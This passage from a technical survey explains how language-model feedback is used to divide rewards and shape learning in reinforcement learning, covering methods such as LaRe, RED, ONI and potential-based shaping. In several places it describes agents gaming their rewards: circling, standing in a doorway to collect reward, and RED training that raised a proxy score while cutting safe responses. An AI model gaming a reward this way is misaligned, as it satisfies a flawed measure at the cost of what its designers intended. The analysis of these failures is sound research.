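With a team of agents, the learner also has to work out which agent deserves credit. LaRe can do this by computing the factors for each agent separately, and its performance dropped significantly when Qu and colleagues averaged the rewards across the team. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask a language model about each agent directly. In one of their grids, two agents must press two switches to open a door. The usual team reward rewards both agents for each switch, no matter who pressed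 it, so if one agent learns to press both, the other is rewarded for doing nothing.

Their method prompts the language model with the states before and after a step, described from one agent's point of view, to judge whether that agent's action helped the team. If one agent moved sensibly and the other didn't, the two get opposite verdicts. The prompt tells the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action next, so that an agent gets no credit for waiting to see which switch its teammate chooses. A small network learns a score for each state from these verdicts, and an agent's reward is the rise in its score from one state to the next, or 0 if it stayed still.

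With GPT-4o, agents in the switch task reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, faster than with any of the standard methods, but with the smallest model, Llama-3.1 8B, they learned nothing useful. In a rescue task, where one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach the victims, all the language models worked. GPT-4o's judgments produced slightly faster learning than a rule the researchers had written by hand. That rule always sent the clearing agent to rubble that blocked a path, even when the agent was next to a piece that didn't block one but would have to be cleared later.

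Lin and colleagues also tested how many errors the method can tolerate by flipping some of the verdicts from their own rule. In the switch task, agents failed when the verdicts were 70% accurate and the network received one verdict per pair of states. Four verdicts per pair at the same accuracy produced some useful policies, and four at 80% accuracy produced the best possible return. Repeated verdicts could correct the errors because the flips were random. They won't help when a language model misunderstands the task, because it will repeat the same mistake. Each result comes from three training runs, and the comparison ends before some of the standard methods start to learn properly.

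This method gives credit to individual agents but doesn't divide the team's score among them. The agents' rewards don't have to add up to that score, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues' proof doesn't apply.

### Asking what explains the outcome

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) returns to strict division, in which the language model determines where the reward goes but can't change the total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a record of an episode and names the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight for each. A short program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. The method can repeat these steps for the earlier events, which may have explanations of their own.

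The example comes from Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. An episode ends with a score of 4, made up of 0.5 for collecting wood, 1.5 for making a wooden sword and 2 for reaching stone. The first round of explanation moves the 4 points from the end of the episode to these three achievements. The second round identifies what made each achievement possible and moves some of the reward to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had earned nothing before. The total stays at 4, and collecting wood gets the largest share, 1.6 to 1.8 points, because the later achievements depended on it.

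Corcoll and colleagues compared their method with LaRe and with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that received the whole score at the end of the episode. In Crafter, their method and LaRe earned similar scores in episodes of up to 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps their method earned about twice as much. PPO stayed near the level of random play at every length. In WordCraft, a game about combining items to make new ones, all three methods solved the problems that took two combinations. On those that took three, PPO did little better than chance and LaRe barely learned, while the new method did nearly as well as a version that was given the true recipes.

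Part of the advantage over PPO may come from giving rewards earlier rather than from good explanations. The method's rewards add up to the original total before discounting, but the learner may still discount them. With γ at 0.99, a reward at step 500 is worth 0.007 times its original value at the start of the episode, while the same reward moved to step 10 is worth 0.91 times that value. Almost any method that moves rewards earlier would benefit. The comparison with LaRe is therefore more informative, because LaRe also gives rewards early.

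Common sense about what produces what also helps in both games, and language models have plenty of it. The results were mixed on data from a video app, where the task is to identify which videos kept a user coming back. The best version of the method raised a standard measure of prediction quality by 2 percentage points over equal weights, but hardly changed how well the system ranked videos.

The explanations don't depend on how much anyone values the outcome, so this method is unusually easy to adapt when the objective changes. If the designer later decides that stone is worth more than a sword, they can use the same explanations to divide the new score without calling the language model again. The method doesn't help with episodes that score zero, because there is no score to divide.

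### One score for a whole response

Training a language model by reinforcement learning raises the same problem. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the response is the episode. The score usually arrives after the last token, so a response of 500 tokens has 500 actions but only one reward.

When the score comes from a reward model, researchers can use the model's internals to decide how to divide it. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) use its attention weights, which determine how strongly each token feeds into the final score. A token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the reward. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged by treating it as potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the same conclusion follows from addition, because the weights add up to 1. Each response therefore receives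 its score a second time, spread across its tokens, and the order of the responses stays the same. The drawback is that attention is never negative, so every token in a response with a good score gets some reward, including the mistakes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead have the reward model score the response after every token and pay each token the change:

rₜ = score(prompt, first t tokens) − score(prompt, first t − 1 tokens)

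This method divides the score as RUDDER does but uses the reward model as the predictor, so there is no extra network to train. When the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, the "Yes" at the start of the answer gets the largest reward. The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Subtracting the prompt's score doesn't change which response to a given prompt is best, because the response doesn't affect that score.

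Li and colleagues trained three models to answer questions, using PPO with and without RED. GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of the same models before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training | Average score from the reward model | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA3 | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
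| LLaMA3 | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | PPO with RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

RED raised the reward model's score every time. As judged by GPT-4, it helped the oldest model a great deal, but for the two newer ones, wins and losses rose by about the same amount, leaving little or no net gain. Dividing the score better makes the learner better at earning its proxy reward, even where that reward is flawed. In another experiment that combined helpfulness and harmfulness scores, adding RED to one algorithm (RLOO) raised helpfulness but reduced the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%.

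The attention method did worse than plain PPO on the same questions, with an average score of −0.43 for LLaMA. Li and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't capture what each token contributed. So an uninformative division can worsen results in practice, even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. But when Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's per-token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same, they still got better results than with a single score at the end.

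The delay is much longer for models that reason at length before answering, because their chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens and a checker can grade only the final answer. The standard algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into segments and, after each one, computes the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer and a reference solution. Segments that raise these probabilities get a larger share of the reward. The model doesn't have to generate any extra text, so this takes much less computation than finishing the reasoning many times from each point and counting the correct answers.

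A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 90.8% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, when trained with the divided reward, and 85.0% when trained with GRPO. The divided reward also led on the 2026 edition, 47.5% to 44.2%, but GRPO was slightly ahead on the 2025 edition, 60.0% to 58.3%. Each edition has only 30 questions, so even the largest gap is fewer than two questions. On two other tests, the divided reward led by about 2 points. It also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power, and the extra could have gone to training longer with GRPO.

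The shares in that experiment may not satisfy RUDDER's condition either. Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the shares must add up to 1, but they scaled them so that their absolute values add up to 1. The shares themselves then add up to 1 only if no segment gets a negative share. The method also needs a reference solution, which mathematics datasets usually include but nobody has for a task like polite negotiation.

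When a model acts over many turns, one score covers several whole decisions. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) presents an algorithm, MS-GRPO, that doesn't divide the score but gives every step the episode's total reward. The paper uses it to train a model with 3 billion parameters on two small games. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the player has to cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The trained model's average reward there was 0.57, compared with 0.38 for a model with 72 billion parameters without this training, so undivided credit can work well on a small problem.

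Training went less well on Snake, played on 100 squares against a second snake. The average reward improved from −2.61 to −1.49, but results varied widely across the eight training runs, and the best reached 0.45. A small conventional network trained on the same game scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues blame too little exploration and suspect that imprecise credit assignment also contributed. The derivation above would predict this sort of trouble in longer episodes, but they didn't test a version that divides the score, so the effects of the two causes can't be separated.

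One experiment tested what happens when the goal changes after training. It used a variant of Snake in which the apples are poisonous and eating one loses a point, and the prompt explained this. The best Snake player still went for the apples and did considerably worse than the model it was trained from.

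## Scoring single steps and comparing states

A language model can also give feedback during an episode by judging a single step or choosing the better of two states.

### Judging every step

The most direct method is to describe each step to the language model and ask whether it helped. ELLM, which Du, Watkins and colleagues built in 2023, has the model propose goals instead. The agent earns a reward when a description of what just happened is close in meaning to one of those goals. In the grid, the model might propose picking up the key, and the agent would then earn a reward for the step in which it does so. ELLM measures closeness by comparing the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

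Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, propose a system called CALM. Its language model breaks the task into subgoals, reads a description of each step, and decides whether the step achieved one. Every "yes" adds a reward. They didn't train an agent, but they did test whether the answers were good enough to train one. The test used 256 single steps from a key-and-door task with the text graphics of NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. According to a human annotator, 171 of the steps achieved a subgoal and 85 did not. With a view of the whole game screen, Llama 3 70B did as follows:

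| Who chose the subgoals | Subgoal steps found (of 171) | False alarms (of 85) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 85 | 3 | 0.66 |
| The language model | 165 | 66 | 0.82 |

The F1 score combines the share of real subgoals that the model found with the share of its "yes" answers that were right. Pignatelli and colleagues consider the second result close to human performance, but a model that answered "yes" for every step would score 0.80.

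Subgoals are also much rarer in training than in this test. If one step in 50 achieved a subgoal, then in 1,000 steps the second version would reward 19 of the 20 real subgoals and about 760 other steps. The first would reward 10 real subgoals and about 35 other steps, so most of its rewards would be wrong too, despite its low false alarm rate.

Some of these false alarms may be useful. The models often listed "go to" an object as a subgoal when the annotator did not, and a reward for approaching the key could help an agent. Newer models would probably also make fewer mistakes. But when few steps matter, a model that judges single steps needs an extremely low false-alarm rate.

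*Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) gives the judging model more context. GPT-4 reads 20 steps at a time and lists the helpful ones. When the task is to put two candles in a drawer, for example, it lists putting a candle in a drawer, but not closing an empty drawer. A much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, learns to predict these labels for single steps. The agent then learns to copy the steps that the small model labels as helpful.

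This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the agent receives no reward and ignores the steps the model rejects. Zhong and colleagues tested the method on household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and following directions through street photographs (Touchdown). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in new environments.

| What the agent imitates | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
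|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Demonstrations and actions suggested by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Demonstrations and its own approved steps | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after two rounds of practice in the test environments | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

GPT-4's verdicts were more useful than its suggestions on all three benchmarks, even though it wrote the same amount of text for both. Recognising a good action is easier than finding one, especially in ScienceWorld, which has many possible actions. GPT-4 completed only 1 to 3% of tasks when it acted alone. Most of the improvement came from practice in the test environments, where the small model supplied the feedback instead of GPT-4.

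### The cost of a million steps

Suppose an agent trains for a million steps in episodes of 100 steps. The number of calls to the language model depends on how often the agent needs its opinion:

| Feedback | Calls |
|---|---|
| One verdict per step | 1,000,000 |
| One call for every 20 steps | 50,000 |
| One verdict per episode | 10,000 |
| Comparisons of 3,500 pairs of states, used to train a reward model | 3,500 |

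The last row uses the number of comparisons that Lin, Shi and colleagues collected for a grid with one locked door in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024). That number stays the same however long the agent trains, because the reward model scores every later step.

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on NetHack with a simulator that ran about 30,000 steps per second. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled 11 to 12 game messages per second on one GPU, or about 810,000 in 19 to 20 hours. At those speeds, a million steps take about half a minute to simulate and a full day to label. Labelling every step of their two-billion-step runs would take about five and a half years.

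More GPUs would help, but the simulator is about 2,600 times as fast as the language model. Storing the model's answers works well in a small grid, where the agent keeps returning to the same states, but less well when most states are new.

### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model from comparisons, researchers show the language model two states and ask which is closer to the goal. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each state s a score r(s) and assumes that

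P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Training adjusts the scores to make the language model's recorded answers as probable as possible. If the model ranks holding the key above not holding it in 9 answers out of 10, the two scores should differ by ln 9, or 2.20, because the formula then gives a probability of 0.9. If it ranks an open door above holding the key in 8 answers out of 10, those scores should differ by ln 4, or 1.39. With the starting state, without the key, set at 0, the key state scores 2.20 and the open-door state 3.58. The scores also predict that the model would rank the open door above the starting state 97% of the time, although it was never asked to compare those two states.

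Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. A difference also measures how reliably the language model prefers one state to another, not how much progress separates them. If the model always prefers being one square closer to the key, moving that one square can earn as much reward as picking up the key.

The next choice is how to turn scores into rewards. If the agent receives the score of its current state at every step, it can stand in the open doorway for 80 steps and collect 80 × 3.58, or about 286. Reaching the goal would end the episode and stop these rewards. If the agent instead receives the change in score, it gets no reward for standing still. Rewarding changes in score is a form of potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy under certain conditions.

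Lin and colleagues tried both versions in the grid with one locked door. Both needed either a penalty for every step or a discount to prevent reward hacking. Many of the penalties they tested stopped the first version from learning, while the second was much less sensitive to the choice of penalty.

Asking for comparisons also seems to produce better rewards than asking for a number. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of getting a reward from a language model: comparisons, a direct score from 0 to 5, reward code, and closeness between embeddings. The tasks covered web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Agents received no reward from the environment.

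Only comparisons worked in all four settings. Direct scores were nearly as good on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack, and embeddings did worst overall. Agents trained on comparisons averaged 89.9, while agents trained on rewards designed by people averaged 86.3. However, the 89.9 includes a robot result obtained only after the model that judged the images was trained further.

### Labelling before and during training

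Motif, an earlier system that Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues built in 2023, applied comparisons to NetHack. A language model compared pairs of short game messages, and a reward model learned from its answers before the agent started training. This order avoids slow calls to the language model during training, but it requires messages collected in advance. Motif took them from an agent that had already trained for a billion steps on the game's score. As Zheng and colleagues point out, collecting varied data often requires a reward that already works, and the lack of such a reward is the reason for using a language model.

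The ONI system collects labels while the agent trains. The agent sends new messages to a language model on a separate machine and continues without waiting for a reply. The labels go into a growing dataset, and the reward model keeps learning from it. The agent runs at 80 to 95% of its normal speed. A late label is still useful because the same message, such as "You find a hidden passage", may appear again. ONI labels the newest messages first, so the labels stay close to what the agent is currently doing.

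Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of reward in ONI. The simplest stored a "helpful" or "unhelpful" label for each message and gave no reward for unlabelled ones. The second trained a classifier on the same labels so that it could label new messages too. The third learned from comparisons, as Motif does. They tested the agents on three NetHack tasks with sparse rewards. Two involved finding a staircase deeper in the dungeon, and the third involved finding a character called the Oracle. Agents trained on the task's reward alone failed completely, while all the ONI agents did much better. The classifier version matched Motif on both staircase tasks and on the game's score, but not on finding the Oracle.

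Comparisons brought no clear gain over the classifier. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the tasks take place early in the game, where the agent sees few different messages. Sorting these messages into helpful and unhelpful may be enough at that stage, and finer distinctions may matter more later.

ONI labelled at most about 0.04% of the observations. Using four GPUs instead of one produced far more labels but hardly changed the results. Discarding 99% of the labels badly hurt the version that only stored labels, but not the classifier. On these tasks, then, the number of labels did not limit the agents' performance.

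An adapted version of ELLM performed almost as well. To avoid billions of calls, Zheng and colleagues replaced its embeddings with a much simpler method that records which words a text contains but not their order. They then gave it two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. The two agents behaved almost identically because the goals use nearly the same words. The simplest version of ONI, whose labels came from a language model, produced two clearly different agents.

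### Why learning speeds up

Klissarov and colleagues also tested their comparison method on a grid with a key, a door and a goal. The reward model gave high rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent that received only the final reward.

They explain this by comparing the learned rewards with the value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from each state. As agents improved, their value functions became more similar to the rewards from the language model. In Wordle, the rewards matched the value function of a near-optimal player almost perfectly. So the language model ranks states roughly as a skilled agent would, even when the agent being trained is still a beginner. For example, holding the key has almost no value for a beginner that never uses it, but the reward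 model already scores it as progress.

Such a reward reduces how far ahead the agent needs to look. If h is an estimate of each state's value, an earlier formula that Klissarov and colleagues use changes both the reward and the discount:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ × expected h(next state)

new discount = λγ

With λ at 1, this is the original problem, and with λ at 0 the agent looks only at the next state. When γ is 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, steps. Setting λ to 0.9 lowers the discount factor to 0.891 and the horizon to about 9 steps. Credit then has to pass back through far fewer steps, but mistakes in h affect the agent's behavior more.

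The estimate must also be accurate in the states the agent visits, which change as it learns. This is a reason to keep collecting labels during training, as ONI does.

The similarity to a good value function could plausibly explain the faster learning, but the grid experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The other agent received a reward only at the goal, so the improvement could come partly from more frequent rewards of any reasonable kind. A comparison with equally frequent but less accurate rewards would separate the two effects.

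### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

The language model will sometimes choose the wrong state. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm if its answers are inconsistent. Suppose it prefers A to B in a share c of its answers, and let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the same preference. Training minimises

−c × log p − (1 − c) × log(1 − p)

For a single pair, this is smallest when p = c, which means that

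r(A) − r(B) = ln[c / (1 − c)]

If the answers split evenly, c is 0.5 and the scores are equal, so an agent rewarded for changes in score receives nothing for moving between the two states. A 60–40 split gives a score difference of only 0.41, compared with 2.20 for a 90–10 split. The less consistent the language model's answers are, the smaller the reward. In practice, each state's score also depends on other comparisons, so the actual differences only approximately match these values.

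Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of consecutive states, where guessing would be right half the time. In the grid with one locked door, the results were:

| Language model | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy of the reward model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 55% |
| Mixtral | 65% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 98% |

Training the reward model removed many of Mixtral's and Llama 3 70B's errors, because similar states share information. With one answer per pair, agents learned quickly from the two better models but failed to solve the grids with locked doors when using the two weaker ones. Asking Mixtral about each pair five times sped up learning.

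GPT-4 reached 99% accuracy in a harder grid with two locked doors, but the prompt gave it a lot of help. An earlier version of the work, *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), prints the prompt, which lists the rooms in the order the agent must visit them and demonstrates how to judge a move by counting squares to the next exit. The result shows that GPT-4 can follow a route and count, but not that it would work out the route itself.

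Lin and colleagues also tested repetition with artificial errors in the two-door grid. When only 60% of answers were correct, the agent learned nothing from one answer per pair, but with ten per pair it came close to the best possible return. As in the switch task with two agents, the errors were random, so repetition could correct them.

Repeated queries do not correct consistent errors. Consider two models that are both 60% accurate. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every pair, so with enough repetition all its score differences have the correct sign, though they are small. The second is always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 40%, and its wrong answers produce rewards as large as its right ones, however often it is asked.

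In the key-and-door grid, for example, a language model might always prefer squares closer to the goal, even when the agent still needs a key in the opposite corner. These preferences would be consistent with each other, but every step towards the key would lower the score. An agent trained only on this reward would learn to stand against the wall on the side nearest the goal.

Lin and colleagues prompted language models to compare the speed of a simulated one-legged robot in two consecutive states. The robot was supposed to hop forward without falling. Agents trained on changes in score did worse than those rewarded with the score itself. The researchers hypothesize that weaker language models made a consistent error by encouraging ever faster movement.

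Some consistent errors can be detected by turning them into inconsistent ones. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, its answer will often change when the order is swapped. RL-SaLLM-F, the system in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), uses this check. GPT-4o-mini compares two short stretches of a robot arm's movement, written out as coordinates, and the system keeps the answer only if the model prefers the same stretch after the swap.

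On a task where the arm must press a button, this check raised label accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8%. If the errors were independent, two matching answers would be right 0.582² / (0.582² + 0.418²), or 66%, of the time. The actual figure is close, so many of the errors probably came from chance or the order of the options. But more than a third of the labels that passed the check were wrong, and the agent still failed to press the button.

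The task was difficult partly because both movements were usually bad early in training, often in different ways. Tu and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o-mini to write an imagined movement that would do better, and trained the reward model to prefer it to the real one. Label accuracy rose to 72.3%, partly because the agent improved and produced movements that were easier to compare. On several robot tasks, the full system matched or beat agents trained with labels from the simulator's own reward.

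Tu and colleagues also found that treating inconsistent pairs as ties produced a worse reward model than discarding them. This qualifies the argument that inconsistency does little harm. A tie teaches the reward model that two states are equally good, which is wrong if one of them is much better. If the language model gives inconsistent answers about whether picking up the key helps, the agent gets no reward for picking it up and again has to reach the goal by chance.

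### What a single state cannot show

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can evaluate states without a written description. Klissarov and colleagues used a small one, PaliGemma, to reward a simulated robot arm based on camera images. Agents succeeded only 15% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. Training PaliGemma on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o raised the success rate considerably, so the earlier failures were at least partly due to its poor interpretation of the images.

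Even with better vision, a model would miss some information when scoring a single state. Tu and colleagues note that one image of a robot arm near an object can't show whether the arm is approaching or moving away, so their system compares stretches of movement. A single state in the grid doesn't show intent either. Two agents may be standing at the door with the key, one about to unlock it and the other there by chance, but a score based on the state is the same for both.

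Some goals, such as avoiding repetition, depend on history, so even a good judge needs a record of the past to score them. In NetHack, an agent can keep earning reward by repeatedly producing a message that the language model rates highly. Motif therefore divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so the third appearance earns 1/27 of the original amount. Klissarov and colleagues got similar results without counting messages by showing the language model two sequences of observations and asking it to avoid repetitive ones. Performance collapsed when they let the reward depend only on the current observation or when they collected all the labels before training.

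Harm that appears later is even harder to detect. In a grid with two locked doors and a key that works only once, opening the wrong door looks like progress because the agent has used the key and can enter a new room, but it can no longer reach the goal. A judge that knows the whole map might notice the mistake, but one that sees only the area around the agent would probably approve. Even a judge that reads 20 steps at a time, as GPT-4 did for the Language Feedback Models, would miss the mistake if the agent took 50 steps to reach the dead end.

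## Progress estimates that leave the best policy unchanged

The simulated cyclist that rode in circles comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that the circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Suppose the agent earns 0.01 for each metre it moves toward the goal and loses nothing for each metre it moves away. On a circle 60 metres across, it can then earn 0.6 every lap for as long as it keeps riding.

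Subtracting 0.01 for each metre lost would make the net reward for a lap roughly zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turn this repair into a general rule in the paper covered by Klassen's slides. Designers can use the rule with any estimate of progress, including a language model's, and errors in the estimate will not change which policy is best.

### A sum in which almost everything cancels

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the agent is to finishing. When the agent moves from s to s′, shaping adds

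F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward. The agent gains the potential of the state it enters, slightly discounted, and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. The γ here must be the learner's own discount factor.

In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every potential in between, which leaves only the two ends:

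γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the final state has a potential of zero, the first term is zero. If the task never ends, the first term approaches zero as long as Φ is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it doesn't control where it starts. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

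The proof never uses the assumption that Φ is sensible. Here is a three-step version of the key-and-door episode with γ at 0.9 and a starting potential of 0:

| Step | Task reward | Sensible Φ after the step | Shaping reward | Absurd Φ after the step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0 | 0.5 | +0.45 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Opens the door | 0 | 0.8 | +0.22 | 5 | +6.5 |
| Reaches the goal | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −5 |
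| Discounted total | 0.81 | | 0 | | 0 |

Individual rewards inside a loop can still be positive, as Bahrpeyma points out. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 0.99, and an agent stands still 50 metres away. Each step earns 0.99 × (−50) + 50, or 0.5. Over an endless task, these rewards add up to a discounted total of 50. Standing still gives no advantage, though, because every other policy also collects −Φ(s₀), or 50, in shaping rewards.

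The discount in the formula also matters. In the grid with the hand-written dense reward, a step towards the key added 0.01 and a step back subtracted 0.01. With γ at 0.99, the later loss counts for only 0.0099, so each round trip gives a net gain of 0.0001. This is harmless in this grid, but larger bonuses would produce larger gains.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Someone who can't check a language model's estimates in every state therefore has a good reason to use this form.

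The guarantee is that shaping preserves the best policies under the task's own reward, even if that reward is faulty. If the test for success checks only whether the agent is on the goal square, a policy that slips through a gap in the wall is still among the best after shaping. A task reward is also necessary, because shaping rewards alone give every policy the same return, so doing nothing would be among the best policies.

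### A wrong potential can still waste time

The proof concerns the policy that training should eventually find, not how long training takes to find it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora showed that for a simple learner that keeps a table of values for its actions, shaping with the potential Φ has the same effect on updates as starting the table at Φ. The potential so acts as a set of initial guesses, which experience then corrects.

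If the guesses are perfect, meaning Φ equals each state's value under the best policy, the best action has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a shaped value below 0. The agent can then choose well by looking one step ahead. If the guesses are backwards, the agent starts out avoiding the key and has to unlearn that.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) measured how much accuracy matters. Their system learns a score from a small vision-language model's comparisons of images, then maps it to a range of 0 to 0.9 to obtain Φ. They compared it with a version of an existing method, RL-VLM-F, that was modified to add a learned score directly to the task's reward. The tasks came from Meta-World, a set of exercises for a simulated robot arm, and from a simulated kitchen.

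Shaping with the potential sped up learning on all the tasks. Adding the score directly worked about as well on two of them but interfered with learning on three others. In one of those three, a button-pressing task, the model's labels were right only 59% of the time, yet agents using the potential learned faster than agents using a dense reward designed by people. On two other tasks, the labels were no better than chance, and the potential helped only slightly.

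Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy on a door-opening task. Labels that were at least 60% accurate sped up learning, and more accurate labels generally sped it up more. Labels that were mostly wrong tended to slow the agents down at first. But even when every label was wrong, the agents learned the task and eventually overtook agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping rewards made the agents explore more efficiently even while pointing them the wrong way.

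That result is encouraging, but a robot arm in front of a door will sometimes open it by chance. In a long task with only one route to success, a backwards potential could keep the agent away from that route for the whole training run, so that it never finds the best policy even though the potential leaves that policy unchanged.

Practical learners are also sensitive to details that make no difference in theory. Adding a constant c to every potential changes each shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c, which does not change the ranking of policies. Bahrpeyma describes experiments with neural networks in which such a shift measurably improved learning.

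### One progress function for the whole task

A language model can supply Φ as a program. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents PRM4RL, a system that gives GPT-4o a description of the robot, the objects and the task as Python code. In a single reply, GPT-4o lists the subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes two functions. One uses the current state to determine which subtask the robot has reached, and the other computes progress.

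Progress is the number of completed subtasks plus a fraction for the current one, so a robot halfway through its second subtask has a potential Φ of 1.5. The agent's reward is the shaping term F plus a bonus for success. The proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged applies because Φ depends only on the state. GPT-4o is not used once training starts, so it is not needed to score every step.

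Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, another robot simulator, with five training runs per task. They compared it with an adapted version of ELLM, reward code from Text2Reward, and the dense rewards experts wrote for the benchmarks. PRM4RL learned faster and succeeded more often on nearly all the tasks. The gaps were largest on picking an object out of a hole in Meta-World and standing a peg upright in ManiSkill, where the other methods' success rates stayed below 15% and PRM4RL's came close to 100%.

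The agent also receives a description of its current subtask, which could explain part of the advantage. Without the description, it learned more slowly on Meta-World but still beat Text2Reward. Giving the description to agents trained on the experts' reward made little difference to their performance. So most of the improvement seems to come from the progress reward.

In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents the progress number itself at every step instead of the change in it. Their success rose at first and then fell, while their reward kept rising. An agent rewarded this way can keep collecting reward by staying in a state with high progress, like the agent that stands in the open doorway.

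The paper prints a program that GPT-4o wrote for picking up an object and moving it to a goal, and the program contains several errors. It calculates the gripper's "initial" distance to the object from the gripper's current position. Until the object moves, the initial and current distances are therefore equal, and the program reports no progress until the gripper is close enough to count as having finished the first subtask. The program also gets the "initial" distance to the goal wrong, using the distance between the object's current position and its starting point. As a result, progress falls far below zero just after the lift, when it should be about 2, and climbs towards 3 only as the object nears the goal. Once the object arrives, the program returns 1 instead of at least 3.

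If the agent received the progress number as reward at every step, the drop on arrival would make it worthwhile to hold the object just short of the goal forever. The shaping formula removes that incentive. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of 3 just before arrival, the agent receives a shaping reward of −2.01 on arriving and −0.01 for each step it remains there, for a discounted total of −3. Holding the object just short of the goal gives −0.03 per step, which also totals −3. The success bonus then makes arriving the better choice, although an agent that experiences the immediate loss first may take a while to discover this.

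### Scoring progress towards the current subgoal

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) instead keeps using the language model during training. The model first divides the task into subgoals, such as picking up the key and opening the door. As the agent acts, the model scores each state from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant c. A separate check determines when to move to the next subgoal. The model can also revise the plan at regular intervals or when a subgoal takes too long.

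They state a proposition that the best policies remain best for the original task, however wrong the scores are. They contrast this with systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka, whose generated rewards have no such guarantee.

Hounwanou and colleagues' training experiment doesn't test whether the scores help, because they set c to 0, which switches the shaping off. They used a 6×6 version of the key-and-door grid and ran a language model with 14 billion parameters on ordinary processors, where scoring would have required about two calls per step and weeks of computing.

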